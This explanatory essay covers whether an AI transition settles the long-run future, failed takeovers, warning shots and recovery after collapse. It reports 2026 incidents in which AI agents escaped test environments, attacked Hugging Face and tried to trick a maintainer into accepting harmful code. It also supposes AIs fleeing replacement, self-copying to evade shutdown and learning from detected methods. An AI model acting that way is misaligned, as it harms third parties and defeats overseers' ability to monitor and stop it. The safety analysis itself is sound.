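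Nuclear war remains possible for as long as countries can build nuclear weapons, but the move from a world run by humans to one with much more capable AI might happen only once. If it went well, that risk would be over. This makes a sudden fall in risk less strange than it looks on a graph, but the other dangers wouldn't necessarily go away too.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that might be needed for an argument of this kind, from the claim that people will build dangerous AI to the claim that future lives will be good. Five of them concern how aligned AI would keep the risk low:

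- It is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
- It also prevents anyone from building or deploying dangerous misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- No bad actors ever control an AI that simply does what its developers want.
- No unknown danger catches everyone by surprise.

If these five premises were independent and each had a 90 per cent probability, the probability that all five were true would be 59 per cent. At 75 per cent each, it would be 24 per cent. Rethink Priorities does a similar calculation for all 18 premises but warns against taking it seriously, partly because the premises are correlated. For example, an AI that could prevent engineered pandemics would be more likely to be able to stop a misaligned AI. But three of these five premises are about the whole future, and 90 per cent is a lot of confidence that something will never happen.

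Capability may be the easiest of the five to grant, though Rethink Priorities doubts that even very advanced AI could entirely prevent gamma-ray bursts or wars between great powers. It is harder to grant that the AI would stay aligned. The methods for preserving an AI's goals would work for good goals too, but only if somebody had first given it good goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne question what they call the alignment survival story, in which AI becomes extremely powerful but spares humanity because people have aligned it, partly because they argue that AIs will form goals that conflict with human goals.

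The premise about bad actors suggests that bad outcomes may be somewhat more durable than good ones, even when the same technology is available to both. A tyrant with a loyal AI can watch everybody all the time. Rethink Priorities asks what freedoms people would have to give up for an aligned AI to keep them safe, and at what point they would be giving up too much. A society that valued privacy would have to do without some of the tyrant's methods. Its risk of losing a good outcome might be very low, but it would probably be higher than the tyrant's risk of losing power.

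Uncertainty about the risk makes lasting success more likely than a single best guess suggests. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a good civilisation would face a 1 per cent risk in every century, and a 10 per cent chance that the risk would be practically zero. If the civilisation survived 500 centuries, the probability that its risk was practically zero would rise to 94 per cent. Tarsney points out that the same is true of his own model. When people don't know the rate of events, the rate they should expect falls over time, because survival is evidence that it was low all along.

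In an online discussion, Thorstad grants that even a one in a million chance of a strong form of the time of perils can make reducing risk astronomically valuable. He would rather weaken the case with several considerations together than try to refute it with one. A small chance of lasting success may be enough to justify spending money on safety, but the either-way premise requires success to be *likely* to last. On Shulman's picture it would be, given a good transition. If Thorstad's doubts carry over to AI, most good transitions would be followed by a long but limited period of success.

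### Success that people leave open on purpose

In *The Precipice*, Ord hopes that once humanity has reached existential security, it will begin a "long reflection", a period of working out what kind of future would be best before trying to bring it about. Almost anyone would call a transition that led to this a success, but it would still leave the value of the future undecided, because safety from disaster doesn't determine what people will do next.

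In the earlier two-outcome example, the transition settled 97 per cent of the long-run variance because every success was worth about the same. If success instead leads to a secure period of reflection, after which the future is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, the share falls to 55 per cent. Premise 4 fails in this case even though nothing has gone wrong, because people have chosen not to settle the long-run future yet.

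Whether they should make that choice depends on how well they can correct their mistakes. Suppose a society could either freeze its present arrangements forever or stay open to changing them. If it freezes them, its chance of a good future is the chance that they are already good. If it stays open, its long-run chance of being in a good state is *e*/(*e* + *l*), where *e* is now the chance per century of correcting a bad arrangement and *l* the chance of spoiling a good one. If correction is three times as likely as spoiling, this is 75 per cent. A society that was 60 per cent sure its arrangements were good would then do better to stay open. One that was rightly 90 per cent sure would do better to freeze them, but a society with bad arrangements might be just as sure.

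Keeping the future open requires some settled rules. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that one country or company could use a temporary technological lead to seize the solar system's resources, which might give it a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth from the Sun. It could then outgrow everyone else without fighting them. Forethought therefore discusses space governance as a way to "keep our options open". Whoever enforced such rules would need enough power to stop the most ambitious state or company, and might be tempted to use that power to impose their own values.

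A long reflection might also end early. If there were a 5 per cent chance per century that some faction cut it short, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries. If it were completed, and people then agreed on a future and made it permanent, they would be deciding long after the AI transition. They would also have more influence over the value of the future than the people who had only kept the choice open.

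## Failed takeover attempts and AI disasters that humanity survives

An AI takeover attempt can fail, a possibility that premise 2 of the either-way argument leaves out by allowing only catastrophe or success. Engineers might switch off the AI systems before the systems control anything important. Or the systems might hold a power grid, a region or a large share of the world's computers for weeks or years before people regain control. AI can also cause a disaster without trying to take control, for example if a system running a chemical plant makes a mistake, or if terrorists use AI to design a virus. In all these cases humanity survives with most of its institutions working. Disasters large enough to end industrial civilisation raise different questions.

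RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run an exercise called *Infinite Potential* that simulates a partial AI takeover. Participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They first face a global cyberattack. A week later in game time, they learn that it comes from uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive, which are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and undermining economies and armed forces. One of the participants' main needs was a reliable way to establish who was behind the attack, which suggests that people in the middle of a partial takeover might not recognise it as one.

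An AI capable of planning a takeover might try before it was likely to win if it were running out of time. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* imagines a model that flees its developers because it thinks designing its own successor is too risky, much as Salib would predict. If the developers are about to replace it with a system that has other goals, a one-in-ten chance of success now may serve its goals better than waiting. Failed attempts would then come mostly from AIs of middling ability, and the next AI to try would probably be stronger.

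### Changing the far future without ending it

The philosopher Nick Beckstead introduced the idea of a trajectory change in reply to Bostrom. Bostrom had argued that the future could contain so many lives that altruists should simply maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) agrees about the stakes but denies that they justify focusing only on existential catastrophe. On his view, events can shift civilisation's trajectory by a little or a lot. An existential catastrophe is a very large shift, but smaller shifts could matter as much if they are easier to bring about.

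For example, suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and that its future is worth *V* if it does. Making every future in which humanity survives 1 per cent better adds 0.008*V* in expectation, as does raising the chance of survival from 80 to 80.8 per cent.

*Past and future trajectory changes* uses the term more narrowly, for changes other than existential catastrophes, and sets three tests. The effects must last extremely long, they must matter morally, and the change must not be inevitable, so something that would have happened a little later anyway doesn't count. The last test is hard for disasters to pass. If the world sets up a safety agency after a disaster this year, but would have set up the same agency after another disaster next year, then this year's disaster only made it happen a year earlier. A failed takeover could kill a million people without changing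 the far future much.

### How a survived disaster could have lasting effects

A government fighting rogue AI would have good reasons to seize data centres, monitor what people ran on them and restrict communications. Governments often keep emergency powers for a long time. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than 45 years later. But 45 years is very short compared with the long-run future. To keep power for far longer, the people holding emergency powers would have to use them to make their own position steadily safer, as in MacAskill's case of escape velocity. Control over who may build AI is well suited to this, because its holders can deny AI to every rival. That control would make another AI takeover less likely and a permanent human dictatorship more likely.

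A ban or long delay matters in the long run only if the world has changed by the time AI development resumes. The delay helps if researchers use it to learn how to align AI, or if governments become better at cooperating. It does harm if chips keep improving in the meantime, making later AI development far more sudden, or if states that break the ban build advanced AI first.

It is also doubtful that a ban would follow. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds in early 2025. They became more sceptical as the study went on, and the results suggested that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. But no AI disaster had yet killed thousands of people, and one that did could change the politics very quickly.

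Disasters also damage some countries more than others. If one of two rivals lost most of its data centres and power supply, the other could gain a lead in AI. The lead would last if AI progress was fast enough to widen it before the damaged country recovered. That would favour the luckier state's values and make a single dominant power more likely. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI systems more resilient so that decision-makers keep as many long-term options as possible. A state that followed this advice while its rivals did not might come out of a disaster ahead, though Frelinger and Mueller don't present resilience as a way to win the race.

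People could also become more hostile towards AI systems. In the short run this would probably make the world safer, since people who distrust AI are slower to give it control of armies and power stations. In the long run it could do harm, because conscious artificial minds might one day greatly outnumber humans. If a frightened generation had written into law, or into the aims of the AI systems that enforce the law, that no machine's interests could ever count, many of those minds might live badly as a result. For this effect to last, the rule would have to survive until such minds existed and then resist correction, and ordinary prejudice might well fade before then.

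People usually hope that a failed takeover or AI disaster would lead to better safeguards. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence from taking over would also stop a dictator or a company that used obedient AI to seize power, so they would reduce the risk of a bad human lock-in as well. But these defences would have to work against systems far more capable than the one that failed, and somebody would have to maintain them long after most people had forgotten why they were needed.

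The response to a rogue AI could do more damage than the attack. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three last resorts against an AI that has already spread around the world. Governments could explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), Vermeer found that none was reliable and all could cause catastrophic collateral damage. A rogue AI could be hard to stop because, as Vox explains, today's models already run in several data centres at once. An AI trying to avoid shutdown could copy itself to every server within reach, so stopping it might require shutting down much of the internet.

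Blackouts and broken supply chains would have long-run effects if they changed which country led in AI or set off a much larger collapse, and nearly all of those effects would be bad. Hunter AIs carry a different risk. They would need access to most of the world's computers to do their job, and somebody would still control them after the emergency, which could give that person or group the most effective emergency power.

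### Would a warning make the next attempt less likely to succeed?

AI safety researchers often talk about a "warning shot", a failure serious enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. A failed takeover attempt would expose a weakness defenders had missed, leave records to study, and make safety work easier to fund. But later models might learn from published accounts which methods people had detected. Defences built after a clumsy attempt would also tend to stop other clumsy attempts, so the next one to get far would probably be more careful.

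A failed takeover attempt is also evidence that further attempts are more likely than previously thought. But that doesn't mean the failure caused them to be more likely, and even if it is terrible news, the failure could still reduce the danger.

Takeover may not become less likely overall even if each later attempt is less likely to succeed. If there are *n* more attempts and each independently succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The figures below are only illustrations.

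| Response to the warning | Later attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 20% | 67% |
| Better defences | 5 | 10% | 41% |
| Better defences, but twice as much AI in use | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| A race, with no better defences | 10 | 20% | 89% |

If better defences persuade people that it is safe to use twice as much AI, the extra use cancels nearly all the benefit. A warning that could lead either to better defences with no extra use or to a race reduces the overall risk only if the chance of better defences is above 46 per cent.

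Nuclear power has a well-documented case of a missed warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. They found the fault after about 20 minutes, before it did serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged colleagues to send other plants clearer instructions. The instructions had still not gone out in March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted.

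Safeguards did improve after that accident, the second warning. The American nuclear industry founded an institute to inspect plants and improve training, and it still operates more than four decades later. Orders for new reactors, already falling, then stopped for about 30 years, partly because of the accident.

Smallpox research followed a similar course. In 1966 a photographer at the medical school in Birmingham, England, caught a mild form of the disease, probably from the smallpox laboratory in the same building. In 1978 Janet Parker, another photographer working there, caught the severe form and died. The World Health Organization had already been asking laboratories to give up the virus. Within about five years of her death, only two laboratories, one American and one Soviet, officially still held it, and the limit of two remains in place.

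In both cases the first warning achieved little, and a second, more harmful one changed practice for decades. This pattern is less encouraging for AI, because the next AI would probably be more capable than the last, whereas neither the valve nor the virus became more capable between the two accidents. If the second takeover attempt succeeded, there might be nobody able to learn from it.

### The incidents of 2026 and what they changed

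In the 2026 incidents, AI agents went far beyond what anyone had authorised while trying to complete tasks people had given them. None of the incidents was a takeover attempt, but they are small-scale evidence of how institutions respond to a warning.

The best-known incident began in July, when OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences. Many people called it a warning shot, but they disagreed about what the lesson was. In *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) quote experts who wanted better testing. They also quote Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who took the attack as a warning "to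 not make them smarter".

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions that AISI counted. In the worst case, an agent tried to trick a software maintainer into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the agents had not escaped. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, and AISI found no resulting harm. But it admitted that the margin for avoiding harm had sometimes been narrow and had depended on human vigilance.

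AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved as intended, and monitoring that can block an agent during a test. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that open access was no longer AISI's standard practice. By then, AISI had done extensive work on isolation and monitoring and had turned to the models' alignment (AISI, 2026). By early December, the new approach had been in place for about four months.

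The follow-up research shows how easily people could dismiss such a warning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. Improved training would make another incident less likely, whereas a better ability to recognise tests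 would mostly make the problem harder to see.

OpenAI had two warnings in quick succession. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some training for two weeks and announced new rules in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that under these rules, monitoring tools would raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff would pause the work if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network controls. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. But stopping the work took two and a half hours, which looks much slower than the August rules allowed.

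OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, a pause of 11 days. It added two independent layers of blocking to the network. The rules that followed were meant to last longer:

- OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, adds that a second member of staff must write a dissent and that each senior reviewer has a veto.
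- OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets different safeguards for research, use by staff and public release, and 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review before each move.
- Frontier training now takes place offline, and a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack its new barriers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Such testing is a good way to find weaknesses before an uncontrolled agent does, but the results also suggest that the barriers will need constant repair as models improve. The November rules were only weeks old in early December, and a company can rewrite its own rules.

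Pessimists can find plenty of support in this record. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives that monitoring during tests was inadequate. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes from the September incident that the first fixes were insufficient.

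A warning can also prompt the wrong response. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Regulators may not even hear about the next incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, finds that European law covered the Hugging Face attack but may not cover future ones.

The warning did not end competition either. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, dozens of companies had formed an alliance to build open-source defences, and many had signed a letter against banning models that anyone can download. Such models help defenders but are very hard to recall. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some releases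 or paused some work, but that "neither is stopping."

So far, the evidence better fits a combination of improved defences and more AI use than a serious slowdown or a race with no precautions. It provides little evidence of how governments would respond to a disaster that killed thousands of people, because the incidents of 2026 were minor enough for companies to deal with mostly by themselves.

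### One failed attempt, two futures

Imagine that in 2032 AI agents seize the control systems of a large power grid. Engineers win back control after four days, but 3,000 people have died.

The same failed AI attack on a power grid could lead to very different futures, depending on when it happens. In one scenario, American and Chinese diplomats already have a draft treaty on AI. Their governments sign it within a month and create an agency with sole authority over large data centres, enforced by AI inspectors that no country can switch off. The agency takes over cybersecurity, then arms control, and eventually most of the work of national governments. It is still in power a million years later. In the other, the attack comes in the middle of a trade war. Each government blames the other, the grid's owner repairs the fault, and ten years later companies are building the AI systems they would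 have built anyway.

The AI agents did the same thing in both worlds. In the second, their attempt had no lasting effect, and people will face the same choices again with more capable AI. In the first, humans responded to the failed attempt by settling the long-run future. Premise 2 does not cover this case, because neither a misaligned AI nor a successful transition settled it. The attack would still not count as a trajectory change if the governments would have signed the treaty the following year anyway.

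How much such an attempt settles depends on how likely people are to respond by building something permanent. Suppose that when the power comes back on, a well-informed observer sees a 20 per cent chance of the world government and an 80 per cent chance of no lasting change. With no lasting change, the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. With the world government, it is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1, and who designs the government settles which at its founding. The expected value is 0.5 with or without a world government, but the response settles about 14 per cent of the variance in the future's value. If the chance of a world government were 80 per cent, the response would settle about 72 per cent.

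The two worlds differ mostly in what people had done before the attack. The diplomats who drafted the treaty and the officials who decided the agency's powers may have affected the far future more than the engineers who saved the grid.

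## Collapse, partial recovery and a second AI transition

A disaster could also leave people alive but without industry. A Happier World, a video channel that summarised the chapter on collapse in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, describes civilisational collapse as an event in which society loses the ability to make most industrial and post-industrial technology. An AI transition could end this way if an AI started a nuclear war or released a virus and then stopped working along with most other technology. Humanity would survive, and no AI would be in control. Whether this settled the long-run future would depend on how far the survivors' descendants could rebuild.

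### What counts as recovery

The forum author Arepo (2022) complains in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* that people use "recovery" to mean very different things. Some mean regaining industry, some regaining today's technology, and some having a space programme that could settle other planets. According to Arepo, *What We Owe the Future* never defines the word, and its discussion of recovery stops at the first industrial revolution.

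The answer changes a good deal with the definition. Jehn (2024) divides the way back into three stages and uses archaeological and historical data to estimate how long each would take under good conditions:

- about 2,000 years from hunting and gathering to early farming;
- about 2,500 years from there to a complex pre-industrial society;
- about 500 years from there to the level of today's richest countries.

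The total is around 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. These times assume that a society makes each step, so they don't show how likely the steps are. Jehn thinks people would probably get back to a pre-industrial level in a few thousand years, unless the collapse had ruined the environment, but is quite uncertain whether they would get further. Complex farming societies arose independently in China, Europe and the Americas, whereas industry arguably began only once, in Britain, and spread from there.

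Settling space is even harder. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), the writer Zach Weinersmith estimates that a Mars settlement able to outlive the Earth would need about a million people, and perhaps many more. The lowest figure he found was 100,000, from an analysis that assumed large advances in robotics. A recovered world would need an economy big enough to send that many people, and it would also have to survive nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI a second time.

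For longtermists, most of the value is in this last stage, so someone who is confident that people would rebuild factories has answered only part of the question.

### Would survivors rebuild industry?

MacAskill is confident that humanity would recover from an extreme catastrophe. In notes to his book, which Arepo quotes, he puts the chance at 95 per cent or more with today's natural resources, and below 90 per cent if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels.

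Luisa Rodriguez studied the question in more detail in 2019 and 2020. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, she considered two paths from collapse to extinction. In the first, the survivors die out fairly soon. In the second, they never regain advanced technology, and a natural disaster eventually kills them. She estimated the chance of avoiding the second path at between 97 and 99.99 per cent, in a draft she published with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong.

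She starts from the roughly 10,000 years it took to get from farming to industry, but one case is weak evidence of how long it would usually take. She expects about 10,000 years if half of all re-runs of history would have industrialised as early as ours did, and about 90,000 if only a tenth would have. She estimates that the remains of the old civilisation would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster than the first time, which gives 100 to 3,700 years on the first assumption and 1,000 to 33,000 on the second. Humans and their close relatives have survived natural dangers for so long that the annual risk of natural extinction is probably below one in 870,000, so natural extinction would be unlikely even during a 33,000-year recovery.

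Much of the speed-up comes from Rodriguez's guess, which she calls very speculative, that surviving institutions and values, such as property rights and respect for science, would make recovery 5 to 10 times faster. Without that factor, her other estimates imply anything from nine times faster to about half as fast. In the slowest case, recovery would take some 165,000 years, and the chance of recovering before a natural extinction would still be about 83 per cent. Her conclusion therefore depends much less on the speed of recovery than on nothing blocking it for hundreds of thousands of years.

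If 99 per cent of people died, about 80 million would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 2500 BC. Rodriguez's worst case is a war with nuclear and biological weapons that kills 99.99 per cent of people and leaves 800,000 scattered around the world. Small groups tend to lose skills, because most pupils are slightly worse than their teachers and a small group has few exceptional pupils to make up for it. The population might also fail to recover. Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that the usual long-run case for prioritising extinction risk relies on an assumption about future global population size. If the population stayed small after a collapse, the survivors' future would be worth less than the usual argument supposes, and new ideas would come more slowly.

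**Knowledge.** Of the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries, Rodriguez counts some 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books can last for centuries in a dry climate. But a surviving example isn't always enough to recover a technique. People mostly lost the ability to build in concrete and didn't regain it until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing in Rome.

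Jehn and Rodriguez differ most over how much such remains would help. China cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years, using technology that other countries had already developed. Jehn thinks survivors would lack this advantage and would need the usual 500 years for the last stage. Rodriguez expects books and abandoned machines to provide some of the same help. They would surely help with things like germ theory and crop rotation, which are easy to use once explained, but survivors trying to build a turbine would find a manual a poor substitute for a foreign engineer.

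**Fossil fuels.** People have burned much of the coal that was easiest to mine, but not all of it. Rodriguez notes that one surface mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. Survivors could reach that coal without advanced equipment, and could also make charcoal from wood. She thinks this would be enough to rebuild once or even a few times, but not many times. MacAskill argues that one reason to stop burning coal is to leave some for survivors. Clover (2022), reviewing his book, expects many people to find this argument absurd or too abstract. It makes sense if one accepts his figures, which imply that using up the easy fuel would roughly double the chance of never recovering.

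Rodriguez later came to think permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because of climate change. Farming began in several places soon after the last ice age, when the climate became stable. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years. That is long enough to use up much of the time her estimate relies on.

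Warming on that scale looks unlikely. *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a report on the website for What We Owe the Future, gave 2.7°C as the most likely warming under the policies of the time, with about a 5 per cent chance of 4°C and well under a 1 per cent chance of 6°C. MacAskill doubts that even seven to ten degrees of warming would lead directly to collapse, in a passage quoted in Schliesser's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022). But even if climate change adds little to the risk of collapse, it could seriously hinder recovery, because a rich world with air conditioning and global trade can cope with heat that people with only hand tools could not.

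Together, these points make it more likely than not that survivors would rebuild industry if they numbered in the hundreds of thousands and the climate were tolerable, but they don't support a figure like 99.99 per cent. Rodriguez lists several ways she could be wrong, including the possibility that the Industrial Revolution depended on extraordinary luck. A 5 per cent chance that any one of them applies would affect the estimate more than everything in her calculation.

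### If AI caused the collapse

Most of this research is about collapse caused by nuclear war or a pandemic. An AI could cause either, and the survivors' prospects would then be much the same, except that they would also depend on what happened to the AI systems.

Some hostile systems might still be running. If they could repair themselves and make new chips, they would be a civilisation of their own, and this would be a takeover rather than a collapse. If they couldn't, they would stop one by one as parts wore out, and human survivors would mainly have to outlast them. Even then, people might not be able to trust any computer that still worked. A hidden program could sabotage a power station when somebody reconnected it, or could have altered digital manuals, which would make paper books more valuable.

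Surviving chips and models could also speed up recovery. Making advanced chips takes specialised suppliers in many countries, so it would probably be one of the last abilities to return. But a group that found working computers, a stored copy of a model and some solar panels could ask it how to smelt iron or treat cholera, and get practical know-how that books convey badly. The group would then have advanced AI long before it had courts, safety researchers or any way to make agreements with other groups. The model might also be a copy of the one that had caused the disaster.

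Survivors of a collapse could reuse machines from the first AI transition only within a few decades, because drives and chips fail without replacements. A quick second transition would rely on those machines, and many of the same people would still be alive. A slow one would come centuries or millennia later, and the people who went through it might know about the first only from books.

Survivors might also refuse to build AI again. Rodriguez doubts that people would reject all technology for long after a technological disaster, because every group would have to agree and enforcing the rule worldwide would itself take advanced technology. She notes that 26 countries have banned genetically modified foods but the rest have not. Rejecting only AI would be easier, since people could have electricity and medicine without it. But a ban with even a 1 per cent risk of breaking down each century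 would probably fail within 10,000 years. Recovery therefore leads to a second AI transition in all but the most determined societies, though perhaps after a long delay.

### Is any setback truly unrecoverable?

Longtermists usually distinguish permanent disasters from those humanity can recover from. Bostrom counts a collapse as permanent if people could never rebuild, for example because the most easily extracted coal, oil and minerals were gone. Ord also includes "unrecoverable dystopias", though, as Arepo points out, he expects even these to end at some point. Ord calls them unrecoverable because they leave humanity much more likely to collapse or die out afterwards than to achieve its potential.

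Arepo objects that the two kinds of disaster differ only in degree. Ord's and Bostrom's cases all keep people on Earth until they die out, much earlier than if they had settled other stars. On this view, a state is unrecoverable if the chance of settling other stars from there is very low. There is no natural cutoff for "very low", and nobody knows what the chance is even now. Every setback lowers it a little. Arepo suggests that even the 2008 financial crisis did, by lengthening the time humanity has dangerous technology but lives on only one planet.

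A later essay, *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (Arepo, 2025), tries to quantify the effect. Suppose a civilisation has a constant annual risk *r* of destroying itself and needs *N* years to get from its first nuclear weapons to settling the stars. Its chance of success is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. A second civilisation, with fewer good ores and less cheap energy, would take *f* times as long, so its chance would be (1 − *r*)ᶠᴺ. A third would take *f*² times as long as the first, and so on.

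If *N* is 120 years, of which 80 have already passed, and the annual risk *r* is 0.1 per cent, the present civilisation has a 96 per cent chance of surviving the remaining 40 years. A second civilisation would have an 89 per cent chance if it faced no greater difficulties, because it would have to survive all 120 years. If its progress took four times as long, its chance would fall to 62 per cent, and a third civilisation, slowed fourfold again, would have a 15 per cent chance. If *r* is 1.6 per cent, the present civilisation has a 52 per cent chance. A second has a 14 per cent chance at the original speed and almost no chance at a quarter of that speed.

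These inputs are guesses, as Arepo admits. The 40 years still to go are double Elon Musk's estimate of the time needed to develop a Mars colony, and Arepo thinks it is hard to estimate *f* even to within a factor of ten. Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested that leftover scrap might make things easier for a second civilisation. Arepo replies that most refined metal could corrode away within about 500 years, and that some is lost each time it is recycled. If people reused it once a decade and lost 5 per cent each time, half would be gone in 130 years. Michael Dickens commented on the essay that its main illustration, in which each civilisation has to climb higher up a tree to find apples, is about how hard it is to rebuild, not what happens afterwards. Arepo accepted this. Dickens still thought there was a good argument that reaching the stars might be harder after a recovery than if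 the catastrophe had never happened.

The objection to the word "unrecoverable" is correct for everything short of extinction, but a disaster that leaves a 95 per cent chance of reaching the stars should still be described differently from one that leaves a 1 per cent chance. Ord already describes dystopias in terms of odds. Greaves defines an existential catastrophe using a threshold for lost expected value, which keeps the distinction without requiring a sharp line.

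Arepo's criticism is more serious for the reassuring half of the distinction, since calling a collapse "recoverable" suggests that people would end up where they were, only later. The loss comes from having to go through the dangerous period again, perhaps with worse odds. The delay itself hardly matters, because 5,000 years is a tiny part of the billion or so that the Earth has left.

### A model of repeated transitions

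Suppose that every AI transition ends well with probability *g*, ends in a permanently bad state with probability *b*, and otherwise ends in collapse, with probability *c*. After a collapse, people recover with probability *q* and face another transition with the same odds. The chance that things eventually go well is

g + (cq)g + (cq)²g + … = g/(1 − cq).

The chance of a permanently bad outcome is b/(1 − cq), and the chance of a collapse without recovery is c(1 − q)/(1 − cq).

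Suppose each transition has a 30 per cent chance of ending well (*g*), a 20 per cent chance of ending permanently badly (*b*) and a 50 per cent chance of ending in collapse (*c*), and that 80 per cent of collapses are followed by recovery and another transition (*q*). After the first transition, 10 per cent of cases have collapsed and never recover, and 40 per cent go on to a second. The second transition ends well in 12 per cent of all cases and permanently badly in 8 per cent. Another 4 per cent collapse and never recover, and 16 per cent go on to a third. In the end, 50 per cent of cases are good, 33 per cent are bad and 17 per cent never recover. Two-fifths of the good outcomes come from a second or later transition.

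If a good outcome is worth 1 and the others 0, the future has an expected value of 0.5 before the first transition and 0.4 just after a collapse. A collapse therefore reduces expected value by a fifth as much as extinction would, and it would not count as an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition. The first transition settles 52 per cent of the long-run variance. Nearly all of the rest remains because people may get another chance after a collapse.

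The odds may not stay the same, though, and the table shows how the final shares change if they don't. In every row except the second, *q* is 0.8 after the first collapse.

| Assumption | Good | Permanently bad | Never recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same odds every time | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Same odds, but recovery is 95% likely | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| Later transitions: 40% good, 10% bad | 57% | 27% | 17% |
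| Later transitions: 15% good, 35% bad | 40% | 43% | 17% |
| Only one recovery is possible | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| AI is safe to build in half of possible worlds | 44% | 38% | 17% |

The last row drops the assumption that attempts are independent. In half of the possible worlds, AI is fairly easy to align, and each transition ends well with probability 0.6 and otherwise in collapse. In the other half, it is very hard to align, and each transition ends permanently badly with probability 0.4 and otherwise in collapse. The first transition has the same overall odds as before, but a collapse is now evidence of being in the hard half, so the chance that the second transition ends well is 24 per cent instead of 30. An observer who knew that alignment was very hard would consider the future settled before the first transition, because no transition in that half ends well.

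In reply to Dickens, Arepo asks how far the outcome of AI is predetermined. If it largely is, building a benign system once would be strong evidence that people could do it again. The outcomes of the first and second transitions seem almost certain to be related to some degree, because alignment is difficult partly due to the nature of minds and computers, which would be the same for everyone. The rest of the difficulty depends on who is building AI and how fast, and a collapse could change that completely.

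### Easier or harder the second time?

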